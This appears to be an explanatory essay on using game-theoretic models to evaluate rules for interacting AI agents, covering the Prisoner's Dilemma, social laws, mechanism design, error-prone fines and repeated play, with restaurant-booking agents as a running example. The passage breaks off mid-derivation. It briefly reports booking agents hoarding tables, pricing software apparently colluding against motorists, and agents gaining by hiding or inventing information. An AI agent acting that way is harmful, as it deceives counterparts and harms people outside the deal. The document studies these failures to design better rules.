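# Using game-theoretic models to evaluate rules for interacting AI agents

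## Games, payoffs and interacting AI agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Economists use it to compare rules for auctions and markets, and researchers now apply the same models to AI agents, meaning software systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act on their own choices. When agents from different owners interact, someone has to choose the rules. That person can use a game model to work out a rule's likely effects before the agents start running.

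Restaurant bookings are a small, current example. On 24 November 2026 Meta launched Muse in Britain, a personal agent that can research purchases and reserve tables for its user. Six days later, Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) described restaurants struggling with automated requests by telephone and online, though nobody has published figures on how widespread the problem is. In the United States, Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, described agents that watch booking sites around the clock and take any table that opens. Barmann tried to book at a San Francisco restaurant the moment it released its tables, but a month's worth went in about 90 seconds. Barmann guessed that agents had taken them. The co-owner of one New York steakhouse said that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled.

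Platforms and developers both have to decide what rules should govern these agents. The booking platform Resy banned a user whose agent had searched for a table at a single restaurant hundreds of times an hour, as Jackson reported in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (2026). Britain's competition regulator has confirmed that existing consumer law covers personal agents, but the duties fall mainly on the companies that supply them. A platform could still cap the number of tables an agent may hold at once, charge a deposit, or require agents to identify themselves. Before letting its own agents haggle, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, consulted law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. A platform could try each rule on live customers and count the unfilled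 tables, but it would be better to know something about the rule's effects beforehand.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game, in the technical sense, is a model of such a situation. It consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each possible outcome is for each player. When the players are AI agents, an agent's payoff usually represents how well the outcome serves the person or firm the agent acts for, known in the literature as the principal.

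The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates with a story about caps. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, and each sends an agent to make the trade. The agents choose simultaneously whether to hand over the cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). If both cooperate, each owner gets a cap worth 2. If both defect, each owner keeps a cap worth 1. If only one cooperates, that agent's owner has nothing and the other owner has both caps, worth 3 in total.

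| | Rose's agent cooperates | Rose's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill's payoff comes first in each cell. Now take the choice from the side of Bill's agent, one column at a time.

1. Suppose Rose's agent cooperates. Cooperating brings Bill 2 and defecting brings him 3, so defecting is better.
2. Suppose Rose's agent defects. Cooperating brings Bill 0 and defecting brings him 1, so defecting is better again.
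3. Those are the only two possibilities. Bill's agent does better by defecting whatever the other agent does.

A choice with that property is called a dominant strategy. A strategy is a full plan of play, but here each agent moves only once, so the plan is just the action. The game is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for Rose's agent too. Both agents defect, and each owner gets 1 instead of the 2 they could each have had.

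As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, and nothing about how the other reasons. Talking does not help if promises are not binding. If Rose's agent promises to hand over the cap and Bill's agent believes it, Bill's agent is choosing between the payoffs in the left-hand column, where 3 is still better than 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. We can find the equilibria by checking each cell. At 2, 2, either agent can raise its owner's payoff to 3 by defecting. At 0, 3, Bill's agent can raise Bill's payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, and at 3, 0, Rose's agent can do the same for Rose. At 1, 1, an agent that switches alone lowers its owner's payoff to 0, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Defecting is also each agent's dominant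 strategy in this game, but a game with three or more actions can have a single equilibrium even though no player has a dominant strategy.

Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Both owners would gain, but neither agent can make the change alone. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement lies on the Pareto frontier. The cell 2, 2 is on the frontier. So are 3, 0 and 0, 3, even though one owner gets 0, because any move away from them would leave the owner who gets 3 worse off.

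The example with the caps is a recent version of an older game. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with the same structure a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. The two players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this was no evidence about a game played once, because repetition lets a player reward or punish what the other did earlier. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of a prosecutor tempting two prisoners to confess in order to explain the game to psychologists.

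The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Booking restaurant tables can be a social dilemma with thousands of players. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Whatever other people's agents do, this user has more choice than one who holds a single table. But if every agent does this, restaurants appear fully booked while tables sit empty, and most users are worse off than if each had held one table. Whether real bookings fit this description depends on the payoffs. If a restaurant charges a high fee for late cancellation, hoarding may not be worthwhile. Many encounters between agents are not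 social dilemmas. For example, two scheduling agents that only need to find a free hour gain nothing by refusing to cooperate.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and, if so, how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to act in a way that achieves it. Driving on the left or the right, for example, is safe only if everyone uses the same side. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old at the time, to follow different conventions for emergency vehicles. One learned the American convention of pulling right, and the other learned to pull left. When placed on the same simulated road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for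 copies without the special training. The experiment shows that two drivers, each following a sensible convention, can block an emergency vehicle that both are trying to let through. Because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting conventions, the failure rate is not an estimate of how often this will happen.

The group defines conflict broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives partly differ. Lawsuits, wars, mutual defection over the caps and the hoarding of restaurant tables all count. But the definition ignores how the gains are divided. If Bill's agent takes both caps, the payoffs are 3 for Bill and 0 for Rose, which is on the frontier and so isn't a conflict. A designer who cares about the division needs a further standard.

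Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that set prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. A study by Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues cite this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude. These programs were much simpler than current agents driven by large language models. In the matrix, the stations are the players, cooperating means keeping prices high, and 2, 2 is the outcome that harms motorists. Whether a rule that helps agents cooperate is good therefore depends on how their cooperation affects people outside the game.

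### Why tests of single agents are not enough

The same report criticized developers for building and testing AI systems "in isolation", although those systems would soon be dealing with one another. Suppose a developer uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to test two candidate agents, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, against a stand-in that cooperates. The cooperator scores 2 and the defector scores 3, so the developer releases the defector, and every other developer does the same. Each copy now meets other copies and earns 1, whereas copies of the cooperator would have earned 2. The agent with the better test result produces the worse population, even though the test measured its score correctly. An agent's payoff depends on both its own behavior and the agents it meets, so a test against a fixed partner cannot show what happens when the partners change.

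Two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, such as chess, are an exception. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build the strongest possible player without worrying about who the opponent will be. Most dealings between people's agents are not like this, because both sides can gain, or miss out, together.

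Making each agent more faithful to its owner would not raise the owners' payoffs in the cap trade, because each agent already serves its owner as well as it can, given what the other does. Both owners still end up with 1. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning agents with the people they serve cannot prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge.

Agents also change their behavior in response to one another, which testing an agent alone cannot capture. In GovSim, a test environment by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents shared a lake of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested in 2024 kept the resource from running out in only 54% of runs. Hammond and colleagues write that such collapses typically begin when one agent takes too much and the others respond by taking more, until the resource runs out.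 The 54% figure is out of date because those models are now well behind the best, but this chain of reactions still appears only when several agents share a resource.

The clearest evidence from real trade is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees a Claude agent each and a budget of $100, and let the agents buy and sell the employees' belongings for a week without human approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the actual goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets. In two of them, it assigned some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold to other Opus agents at an average of $18.63, and to Haiku agents at $24.18. Some of that gap may come from differences in the goods sold, but among items that sold more than once, an Opus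 seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. How well an agent bargains thus depends partly on the model it trades with, and testing the agent by itself cannot measure that effect.

The owners' fairness ratings did not reveal this. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as perfectly fair, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. The participants were volunteers from one office trading with colleagues, and strangers might complain more strongly. But if a platform relies on users to report a bad rule, the rule could go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic added that the policy and legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

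Game models let a designer examine a rule before that point. The designer writes down the game that the rule creates: the players, what the rule allows each of them to do, and what each outcome is worth to them. The designer then forecasts how the agents will play and compares the result with what a different rule, or no rule, would produce. For restaurant tables, an analyst might start from the hoarding game, add a deposit that users lose on every table they leave empty, work out whether users would still gain by holding spare tables, and compare how many people get dinner with and without the deposit. In the matrix above, defecting beats cooperating by 1 in both columns, so any penalty for defecting greater than 1 makes cooperating the dominant strategy, and the forecast payoffs rise from 1, 1 to 2, 2.

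## What a rule does to a game and how it is judged

In this kind of analysis, a rule is anything a designer can set that changes the agents' game, such as a penalty for keeping the cap. The induced game is the game the agents face once the rule is in place.

A full description of a game includes the players, their actions and payoffs, what each agent knows when it chooses, who moves first, and whether an agent can bind itself in advance. A designer may be able to change any of these, and the changes have very different effects.

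### Five ways to change a game

The most direct kind of rule removes an action. Suppose a platform collects the caps and swaps them only if both arrive, returning a lone cap to its owner. Then no agent can end up with two caps. An agent that hands over its cap gets a payoff of at least 1, which is what it had at the start, so offering the trade carries no risk.

A fine, a deposit or a subsidy leaves the actions alone and changes the payoffs, as the penalty for keeping the cap does.

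Rules about information change what an agent can take into account. If the two agents trade only once, showing Bill's agent the full history of Rose's agent makes no difference, because defecting is still dominant. But if agents trade often and every future partner can read their records, an agent that defects today may lose a trade tomorrow. A requirement that booking agents identify themselves is also a rule about information. It does little by itself, but a restaurant that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask for a deposit.

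Changing the order of moves helps in some games and not in others. If Rose's agent moves first and Bill's agent sees the move, Bill's agent still does better by defecting, whatever Rose's agent does. Rose's agent expects this and defects too, so the owners again get 1 each. But taking turns would have helped the two simulated drivers who blocked an emergency vehicle by pulling over to opposite sides, because the second driver could have seen which side the first chose and pulled over to the same one.

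The last kind of rule makes commitments possible. Suppose that before Rose's agent moves, Bill's agent can publish a binding promise to hand over the cap if and only if Rose's agent does. Rose's agent now gets a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, so both agents cooperate without any fine. But someone has to build a mechanism that holds Bill's agent to its promise.

### Social laws

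AI researchers first studied rules that remove actions. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control all the robots, and it would be impractical for the robots to negotiate every time two of them were about to collide. The alternative was a social law, such as keeping to the right of the path, which every programmer obeys and can rely on the others to obey.

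Formally, a constraint pairs an action with a condition and forbids the action in every state where the condition holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. Once the designer has fixed the law, removing the forbidden moves leaves an ordinary system of agents with fewer options.

The two researchers tried this on robots moving around a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Their first traffic law makes every robot follow one fixed route through the whole grid without stopping. Robots never collide, even if they cannot sense one another, but a robot may have to visit nearly all *n*² points to reach one next door. The second law adds a coarser grid of one-way streets. The robot that arrives first at a junction has priority, and robots follow a more elaborate routine inside each block. This law requires that robots can detect their immediate neighbours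 and that the grid is large compared with the number of robots. Under it, a journey that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes roughly 3*n*. On a grid with 1,000 rows, that is about 3,000 steps, whereas a journey under the first law could take up to a million.

Both laws prevent collisions, so a designer cannot choose between them on safety alone. A stricter law lets each robot predict more about the others but leaves it fewer ways to reach its own goal. Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for laws under which an agent can always get where it needs to go, whatever the others do within the law. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a designer only has to find the law once, before the robots start moving. When several laws would work, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000)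 proposes choosing among them by minimality and simplicity.

### Rules, instructions and norms

This assumes that programmers obey the law, which is reasonable for colleagues in one department but less so for rival firms. Tennenholtz pointed out that the theory had neglected this problem in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), and restated a social law as a restriction on the strategies in a game. A law is useful if it leaves each agent at least one strategy that guarantees a target payoff, provided the other agent obeys. A useful law is stable if neither agent gains by breaking it while the other obeys. Tennenholtz mostly considered cautious agents, which judge a strategy by its worst possible result.

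The cap trade fails this test. A law against defecting guarantees each owner 2 if both agents obey, but an agent whose opponent obeys gets 3 by breaking it. No other law could give both owners 2, so no stable law does.

In other games, a looser law can be more stable than a tight one. Suppose an agent gets 2 by obeying the law. If it breaks the law, it gets 5 if the other agent does A and 0 if the other does B. If the law requires the other agent to do A, the first agent gains by breaking it. If the law also allows B, breaking it could yield 0, so a cautious agent obeys. Tennenholtz calls a law that leaves each agent exactly one strategy a convention, and shows that some games have a stable law but no stable convention.

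A ban that an agent can gain by ignoring is closer to an instruction than to a rule. An instruction changes the agent but not the game. Rose can tell her agent to always hand over the cap, but the payoffs stay the same, and if Bill hears about it, he gains by telling his agent to defect. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein explain the distinction by analogy to chess. The protocol, their word for the rules of an interaction, corresponds to the rules for moving the pieces, and a strategy corresponds to how a player decides on the next move.

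An instruction to a language-model agent can work as a rule or only as a request, depending on who can change it. If a platform supplies every agent and users cannot edit the instructions, then "never hold more than one table" removes the option of a second booking, to the extent that the agents comply. If users bring their own agents, the same instruction is only a request, and the platform has to reject the second booking to make it a rule.

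A norm, in contrast, is a pattern that the agents maintain themselves, for example by refusing to deal with anyone who has cheated. It is part of the agents' strategies, so an analyst should look for it in the forecast of play rather than write it into the game. According to *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a group can punish cheats without a central enforcer as long as a cheat does better by paying the fine and staying than by leaving. If future trade within the group is worth 10 to a member and the best alternative is worth 6, the group can fine that member up to 4. The threat of expulsion is not credible if the others would be worse off without the cheat, because they would then prefer to forgive. A designer cannot install a norm directly, but publishing trading records may help one form.

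### The two-stage model

Choosing a rule is itself a move. In the standard model, the designer goes first and sets a parameter θ, such as the size of a fine. The agents observe θ and then all choose their strategies at once. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, write the induced game as

Γθ = [*I*, {*S*ᵢ}, {*u*ᵢ(*s*, θ)}]

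Here *I* is the set of agents, *S*ᵢ is the set of strategies open to agent *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*s*, θ) is agent *i*'s payoff when the agents play strategy combination *s* under θ. The designer scores the outcome with a welfare function *W* and looks for the θ that maximizes *W*(*s*\*(θ), θ), where *s*\*(θ) stands for the equilibria of Γθ.

In this notation, θ appears only in the payoffs. This is enough to represent a fine, or the removal of an action if the analyst gives that action a payoff so low that no agent would choose it. A rule that adds information or allows commitments gives agents new strategies, so the sets *S*ᵢ must also change.

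For example, in the competition in the title, six trading agents bought computer parts, assembled PCs and sold them. In 2003 most of the agents had learned to order huge quantities on the first day, before anyone knew what customers wanted. The organisers hoped to discourage this by charging for storage. Here θ is the storage charge, and *W* is 1 if total first-day orders stay below a chosen limit in every equilibrium, and 0 otherwise.

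After the 2004 qualifying round, the organisers raised the charge fivefold, yet agents ordered 14% more on the first day than the year before. Kiekintveld and colleagues estimated that higher charges do reduce early orders, but not enough. Even at a charge of 320% a year, orders stayed above the target, and the agents almost always lost money. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman concluded in *Empirical mechanism design* (2006) that no reasonable setting of the charge was likely to have worked.

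Searching over θ finds the best rule of the kind the designer thought of, but every rule of that kind may be bad. The search also ignores whatever *W* leaves out. Here, a charge high enough to bankrupt all six agents would have scored a perfect 1, provided it stopped the early orders. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman, 2012) presents a procedure that searches for rules automatically within the same two-stage model, but an automatic search is still limited by how well *W* captures what matters.

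A game can have several equilibria, so the designer also has to decide which to score. Suppose the cap platform is considering two rules, and *W* is the total of the owners' payoffs minus the platform's costs. Under the complaint rule, the platform fines an agent 2 only if the other side complains that it handed over a cap and got nothing back. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium with *W* = 4, since a lone defector gets 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, with *W* = 2, because nobody has grounds to complain and a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses at random and *W* again averages 2. Under the inspection rule, the platform checks every trade and fines every defector 2. Cooperation is then dominant, but if the checks cost 1.5 per trade, *W* is 2.5.

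A designer who scores each rule by its worst equilibrium chooses inspection, which scores 2.5 against 2 for the complaint rule. If the designer instead takes an average, and gives the complaint rule an even chance of ending in cooperation, the complaint rule is the better choice, with 3 against 2.5 for inspection.

Scoring by the worst case assumes that any equilibrium could occur and that avoiding the bad one matters more than reaching the good one. It can reject a rule because of an outcome that would hardly ever happen. Averaging requires a probability for each equilibrium. Kiekintveld and colleagues suggest deriving one from a model of how strategies spread through a population, but the probabilities then depend on guesses made in that model. For the caps, the complaint rule scores better whenever the chance of cooperation exceeds one in four, so a designer who is unsure of that chance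 can't be sure which rule is better. Both methods assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium.

### Criteria for interaction rules

*W* reduces a judgment to one number. Zlotkin and Rosenschein kept the considerations separate, listing five properties that designers might want in a protocol. They were writing about machines built by different companies, whose designers have to agree on a common protocol before the machines meet.

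- Efficiency: an agreement should waste nothing. At a minimum it should be on the Pareto frontier, and among agreements on the frontier, designers might prefer those with a higher total.
- Stability: no company should gain by rebuilding its agent to play a different, manipulative strategy. This matters most in open systems, where new agents keep arriving.
- Simplicity: the protocol should need little computation and few messages. A stable protocol helps here, since agents need not spend effort on outguessing one another.
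- Distribution: the system should not depend on a central decision maker, which could become a bottleneck or bring everything down by failing.
- Symmetry: no agent should have a special role, so that nobody has to settle who plays it.

The five criteria can conflict. When agents know each other's goals but not how much each goal is worth to the other, Zlotkin and Rosenschein's "strict" mechanism is more stable and their "tolerant" one is more efficient. The platform that collects both caps before swapping them is efficient but centralised. Zlotkin and Rosenschein did not rank the criteria and left designers to decide how to weight them.

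Gardner and Ostrom (1991), in *Rules and Games*, used a narrower test, looking for rule changes that lead to a Pareto-improved equilibrium. They applied it to fishing rules in five countries, including Turkey and Canada.

Neither approach protects anyone outside the game, such as motorists who pay higher prices when petrol stations collude. A designer who cares about them has to include them explicitly in *W*.

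### An example where lying stops paying

Stability is hard to achieve when agents have private information, because an agent may gain by misreporting it. For instance, a scheduling agent could invent an appointment to push a meeting to a time its owner prefers. Zlotkin and Rosenschein had been studying such problems since 1989, using an example about postmen.

Two postmen start from a post office on a circular road 8 km around. The first has letters for two houses, one 1 km away in one direction and the other 3 km away in the opposite direction. The second has one letter, for the house directly across the circle, 4 km away by either route. Alone, each would walk 8 km. One trip around the circle passes all three houses, so they can halve the total distance by pooling their letters. But neither can see into the other's bag, so each has to declare his letters first.

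Under the first rule, the postmen divide the declared letters. Neither will accept a division that makes it walk further than it would to deliver its own declared letters alone. If both are honest, then in the efficient divisions one postman carries all the letters around the circle while the other stays behind. They toss a coin to decide who goes, so each expects to walk 4 km.

If the first postman hides the letter for the near house and declares only the 3 km letter, it appears to have a 6 km round trip, so it can refuse to walk 8 km. The only efficient division left gives both declared letters to the second postman, who walks 8 km, no farther than it would alone. The first postman then secretly delivers the hidden letter, a 2 km round trip, so lying cuts its expected distance from 4 km to 2 km.

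Under the second rule, the postmen put all the declared letters into one bag and hold a lottery to decide who carries it. The rule sets *p*, the first postman's chance of carrying the bag, to maximise the product of the two postmen's expected savings, following John Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

1. If both are honest, each would have walked 8 km alone. The first postman saves 8 − 8*p* on average and the second saves 8*p*. The product is largest at *p* = 1/2, so each again expects to walk 4 km.
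2. If the first postman hides the near letter, its savings appear to be 6 − 8*p*. The product (6 − 8*p*) × 8*p* is largest at *p* = 3/8.
3. With probability 3/8, the first postman carries the bag for 8 km and passes the near house on the way. With probability 5/8, it still has to walk 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. The expected distance is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 km.

| First postman's expected walk | Honest | Hides a letter |
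|---|---|---|
| **Divide the letters** | 4 km | 2 km |
| **Lottery for the whole bag** | 4 km | 4.25 km |

The lie lowers the first postman's chance of having to carry the bag, but not by enough to make up for the extra trip. The two researchers proved that an agent never gains by hiding tasks under the lottery rule, as long as doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately.

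Other lies can still work even under the lottery. For example, a postman sometimes gains by claiming an extra letter if he can write it on the spot and produce it when challenged. So a proof that a rule makes honesty the best policy covers only the lies the analyst included in the game. Anyone who changes a rule to stop one lie has to check the others again.

### A fine that sometimes hits the wrong party

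The examples so far assume that every fine reaches the right agent. The political scientist Ostrom (1990), who studied how communities share pastures, fisheries and water, dropped that assumption in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*.

Two herders share a meadow. Each can graze half the number of animals the meadow can feed (cooperate) or as many as possible (defect). Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 11 and the other gets −1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defecting is the dominant strategy.

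An authority now fines defectors 2. If it never makes a mistake, a herder facing a cooperator earns 9 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, and a herder facing a defector earns −2 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and both herders earn 10.

Suppose instead that the authority fines a defector with probability *y*, and fines a cooperator by mistake with probability *x*. On average, a herder then earns:

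| | Other herder cooperates | Other herder defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10 − 2*x* | −1 − 2*x* |
| **Defect** | 11 − 2*y* | −2*y* |

Cooperating is better in the first column if 10 − 2*x* > 11 − 2*y*, which simplifies to *y* − *x* > 0.5. The condition in the second column, −1 − 2*x* > −2*y*, is equivalent because defecting gains a herder 1 in both columns. Cooperation is therefore dominant if *y* − *x* is above 0.5, and defection is dominant if it is below.

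If the authority is equally reliable with both kinds of herder, then *x* = 1 − *y*, and the condition becomes 2*y* − 1 > 0.5, so *y* must exceed 0.75. *Reflections on the commons* gives the same threshold. In an endnote, Ostrom adds that, in general, the two error rates, *x* and 1 − *y*, must sum to less than 0.50, which is equivalent to the original condition, *y* − *x* > 0.5.

| Authority is right | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Both defect | Forecast for each herder |
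|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% of the time | 10 | 9 | −2 | 10 |
| 80% of the time | 9.6 | 9.4 | −1.6 | 9.6 |
| 70% of the time | 9.4 | 9.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

In the last two rows, an authority that is right 80% of the time gets the herders nearly the full benefit of cooperation, while one that is right 70% of the time leaves them worse off than if it had done nothing, because they overgraze as before and also pay fines. Ostrom counts only the herders' payoffs here. If the fines go to something useful, others gain the 1.4 that each herder loses, and the total is 0, as it was without the rule. But the authority's running costs must then be subtracted, and Ostrom complains that policy analysts who recommend central control usually treat those costs as zero.

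"A fine of 2" thus does not fully describe a rule. It produces one game with a careful enforcer and a different game with a careless one, so θ has to include *x* and *y* as well as the amount. A designer also needs the two rates separately. If 95 herders in 100 cooperate, an official who never fines anyone treats 95% of them correctly, but *y* − *x* is 0, so the fine deters nobody.

Raising the fine can make up for poor accuracy, up to a point. With a fine of *F*, the condition becomes *F*(*y* − *x*) > 1. At 70% accuracy, any fine above 2.5 works, and a fine of 3 leaves cooperating herders with an average of 9.1 each after wrongful fines. At 52% accuracy, the fine would have to exceed 25. Cooperators would then lose more than 12 on average to wrongful fines and end up below −2, worse off than on the ruined meadow. At 50% accuracy, no fine works, because cooperators and defectors are fined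 the same amount on average.

The same calculation would apply to a booking platform that penalises hoarding. A user who books two tables because a friend hasn't settled on a day looks much like a hoarding agent, which raises *x*. An agent that spreads its bookings over several accounts looks like several ordinary diners, which lowers *y*.

Ostrom also modelled a rule that lets the herders make a commitment without an official to set the terms. They negotiate a contract in advance, which takes effect only if both agree, and split the cost of hiring someone to enforce it. Since either herder can veto an unequal division of the meadow or the cost, the only feasible agreement is an equal one, which is worth signing as long as each herder's share of the cost is below 10. If the talks fail, each herder gets 0, which is still better than the −1.4 under the error-prone authority.

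This model assumes that the contract's enforcer makes no mistakes, as the simplest version of the fine did. Ostrom expects fewer mistakes because people who use the same meadow every year can see one another's animals and have an interest in reporting a breach. AI agents that meet once through a booking site can't see what the others are doing unless the platform shows them.

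## Equilibrium as a forecast of how agents will respond

The forecasts for the herders were based on what each would gain under the fine. Even accurate records of past behavior can mislead a designer, because they show what agents did before the new rule changed their incentives. Suppose a booking platform's records show that agents hold four tables for each dinner and abandon three. The platform plans to charge $10 for every abandoned table, so a manager expects to collect $30 per dinner. But the agents held spare tables because it was free. Once the charge starts, most will book a single table, and the platform will collect very little.

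Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) discusses the practice of fitting equations to past data, such as how household spending varies with income, and then using them to compare policies. These equations summarise decisions people made based on what they expected. A new policy changes what people expect, so their decisions change and the old equations no longer hold. For example, households base their spending on the income they expect over many years. A temporary tax surcharge cuts this year's income but hardly affects their long-run income, so they spend nearly as much as before. An equation fitted to ordinary changes in income would predict a larger fall in spending.

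Lucas accepted that such equations can forecast well over the short term while policy stays the same. Similarly, the platform's records are a good guide to next week's cancellations if there is no charge. Lucas also thought that responses to a clearly announced rule are easier to forecast than responses to a series of unexplained decisions, which people understand only gradually. A platform that publishes its charge in advance therefore makes the agents' responses easier to forecast, particularly if they can read the terms.

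Simulating the agents does not remove the problem. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a system for testing tax rules on simulated language-model agents before applying them to real people. The agents vote periodically on who sets the taxes, so the rules change along with the economy, and the paper presents this as a way to mitigate the Lucas critique. But it helps only if the simulated agents respond to a new tax as real people would. *Economic World Model* (2026) proposes checking simulated actions against data on real individuals, though such data exist only for rules that someone has already tried.

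Game theorists work out the agents' strategies separately for each rule, which is why the equilibrium *s*\*(θ) in the two-stage model depends on the rule θ.

### From payoffs to an equilibrium

The argument for using an equilibrium as the forecast is short:

1. Agents pursue their payoffs.
2. Agents can notice a better strategy and switch to it.
3. So agents will not stay for long at any combination of strategies where one of them could gain by switching. The combinations where nobody could gain are the Nash equilibria, so we should expect one of those.

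Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example in which this process takes many steps. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The quality of the service is the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if both chose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other's best reply is to drop to 5. They keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and get 2. The only equilibrium is the worst possible service, even though the agents care mostly about quality. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms concerned only with their own payoff would reach this equilibrium.

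Each premise is open to objection. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that many do not pursue the payoffs in the table. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The clearest departures came at the end of games that the models knew would last ten rounds. Defecting in the last round cannot affect later play, so an agent that pursues its payoff defects. Both agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine, then in round eight, and so on back to the start. This argument is called backward induction. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine and never in round ten.

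Gemini's behavior is compatible with pursuing payoffs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. A player who thinks the other might return cooperation for cooperation can gain by cooperating until near the end. But cooperating in the final round doesn't benefit a player, whatever they believe about the other.

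One reply is that payoffs should include whatever the agent cares about, such as fairness. Opus would then be pursuing its payoffs after all, but an analyst could no longer work them out from the rule alone and would have to measure them for each model. Those measurements may not hold for later models. Affonso found that cooperation among Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations, while among OpenAI's smaller models it fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. Size may account for part of that fall, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

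The forecast is more accurate when the game is played once. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine.

Some evidence supports the premise that agents can adjust. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models detected when an opponent changed strategy mid-game and responded within a few rounds. However, reacting to one opponent is easier than finding an equilibrium. No known method quickly finds an equilibrium in every game, even when there are only two players.

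Even agents that pursue their payoffs and adjust quickly may never settle into an equilibrium. Suppose a platform checks for hoarding only when hoarding is common, and agents hoard only when checks are rare. When hoarding spreads, the platform checks more and the agents stop. The platform then checks less, and hoarding can start again. This game has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, but their behavior may keep cycling around it without reaching it.

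These objections have less force when a rule creates a dominant strategy, because it then doesn't matter whether the other agents have finished adjusting.

### Repeated trades and the folk theorem

Suppose Bill's and Rose's agents trade caps repeatedly, with new caps each time. After each trade they meet again with probability δ, so they never know which trade is the last. Each trade has the same payoffs as before: 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

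Each agent adopts a strategy of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other agent defects and then defecting forever. This is an equilibrium if neither agent can get more by defecting now than by continuing to cooperate.

1. If it keeps cooperating, it expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ).
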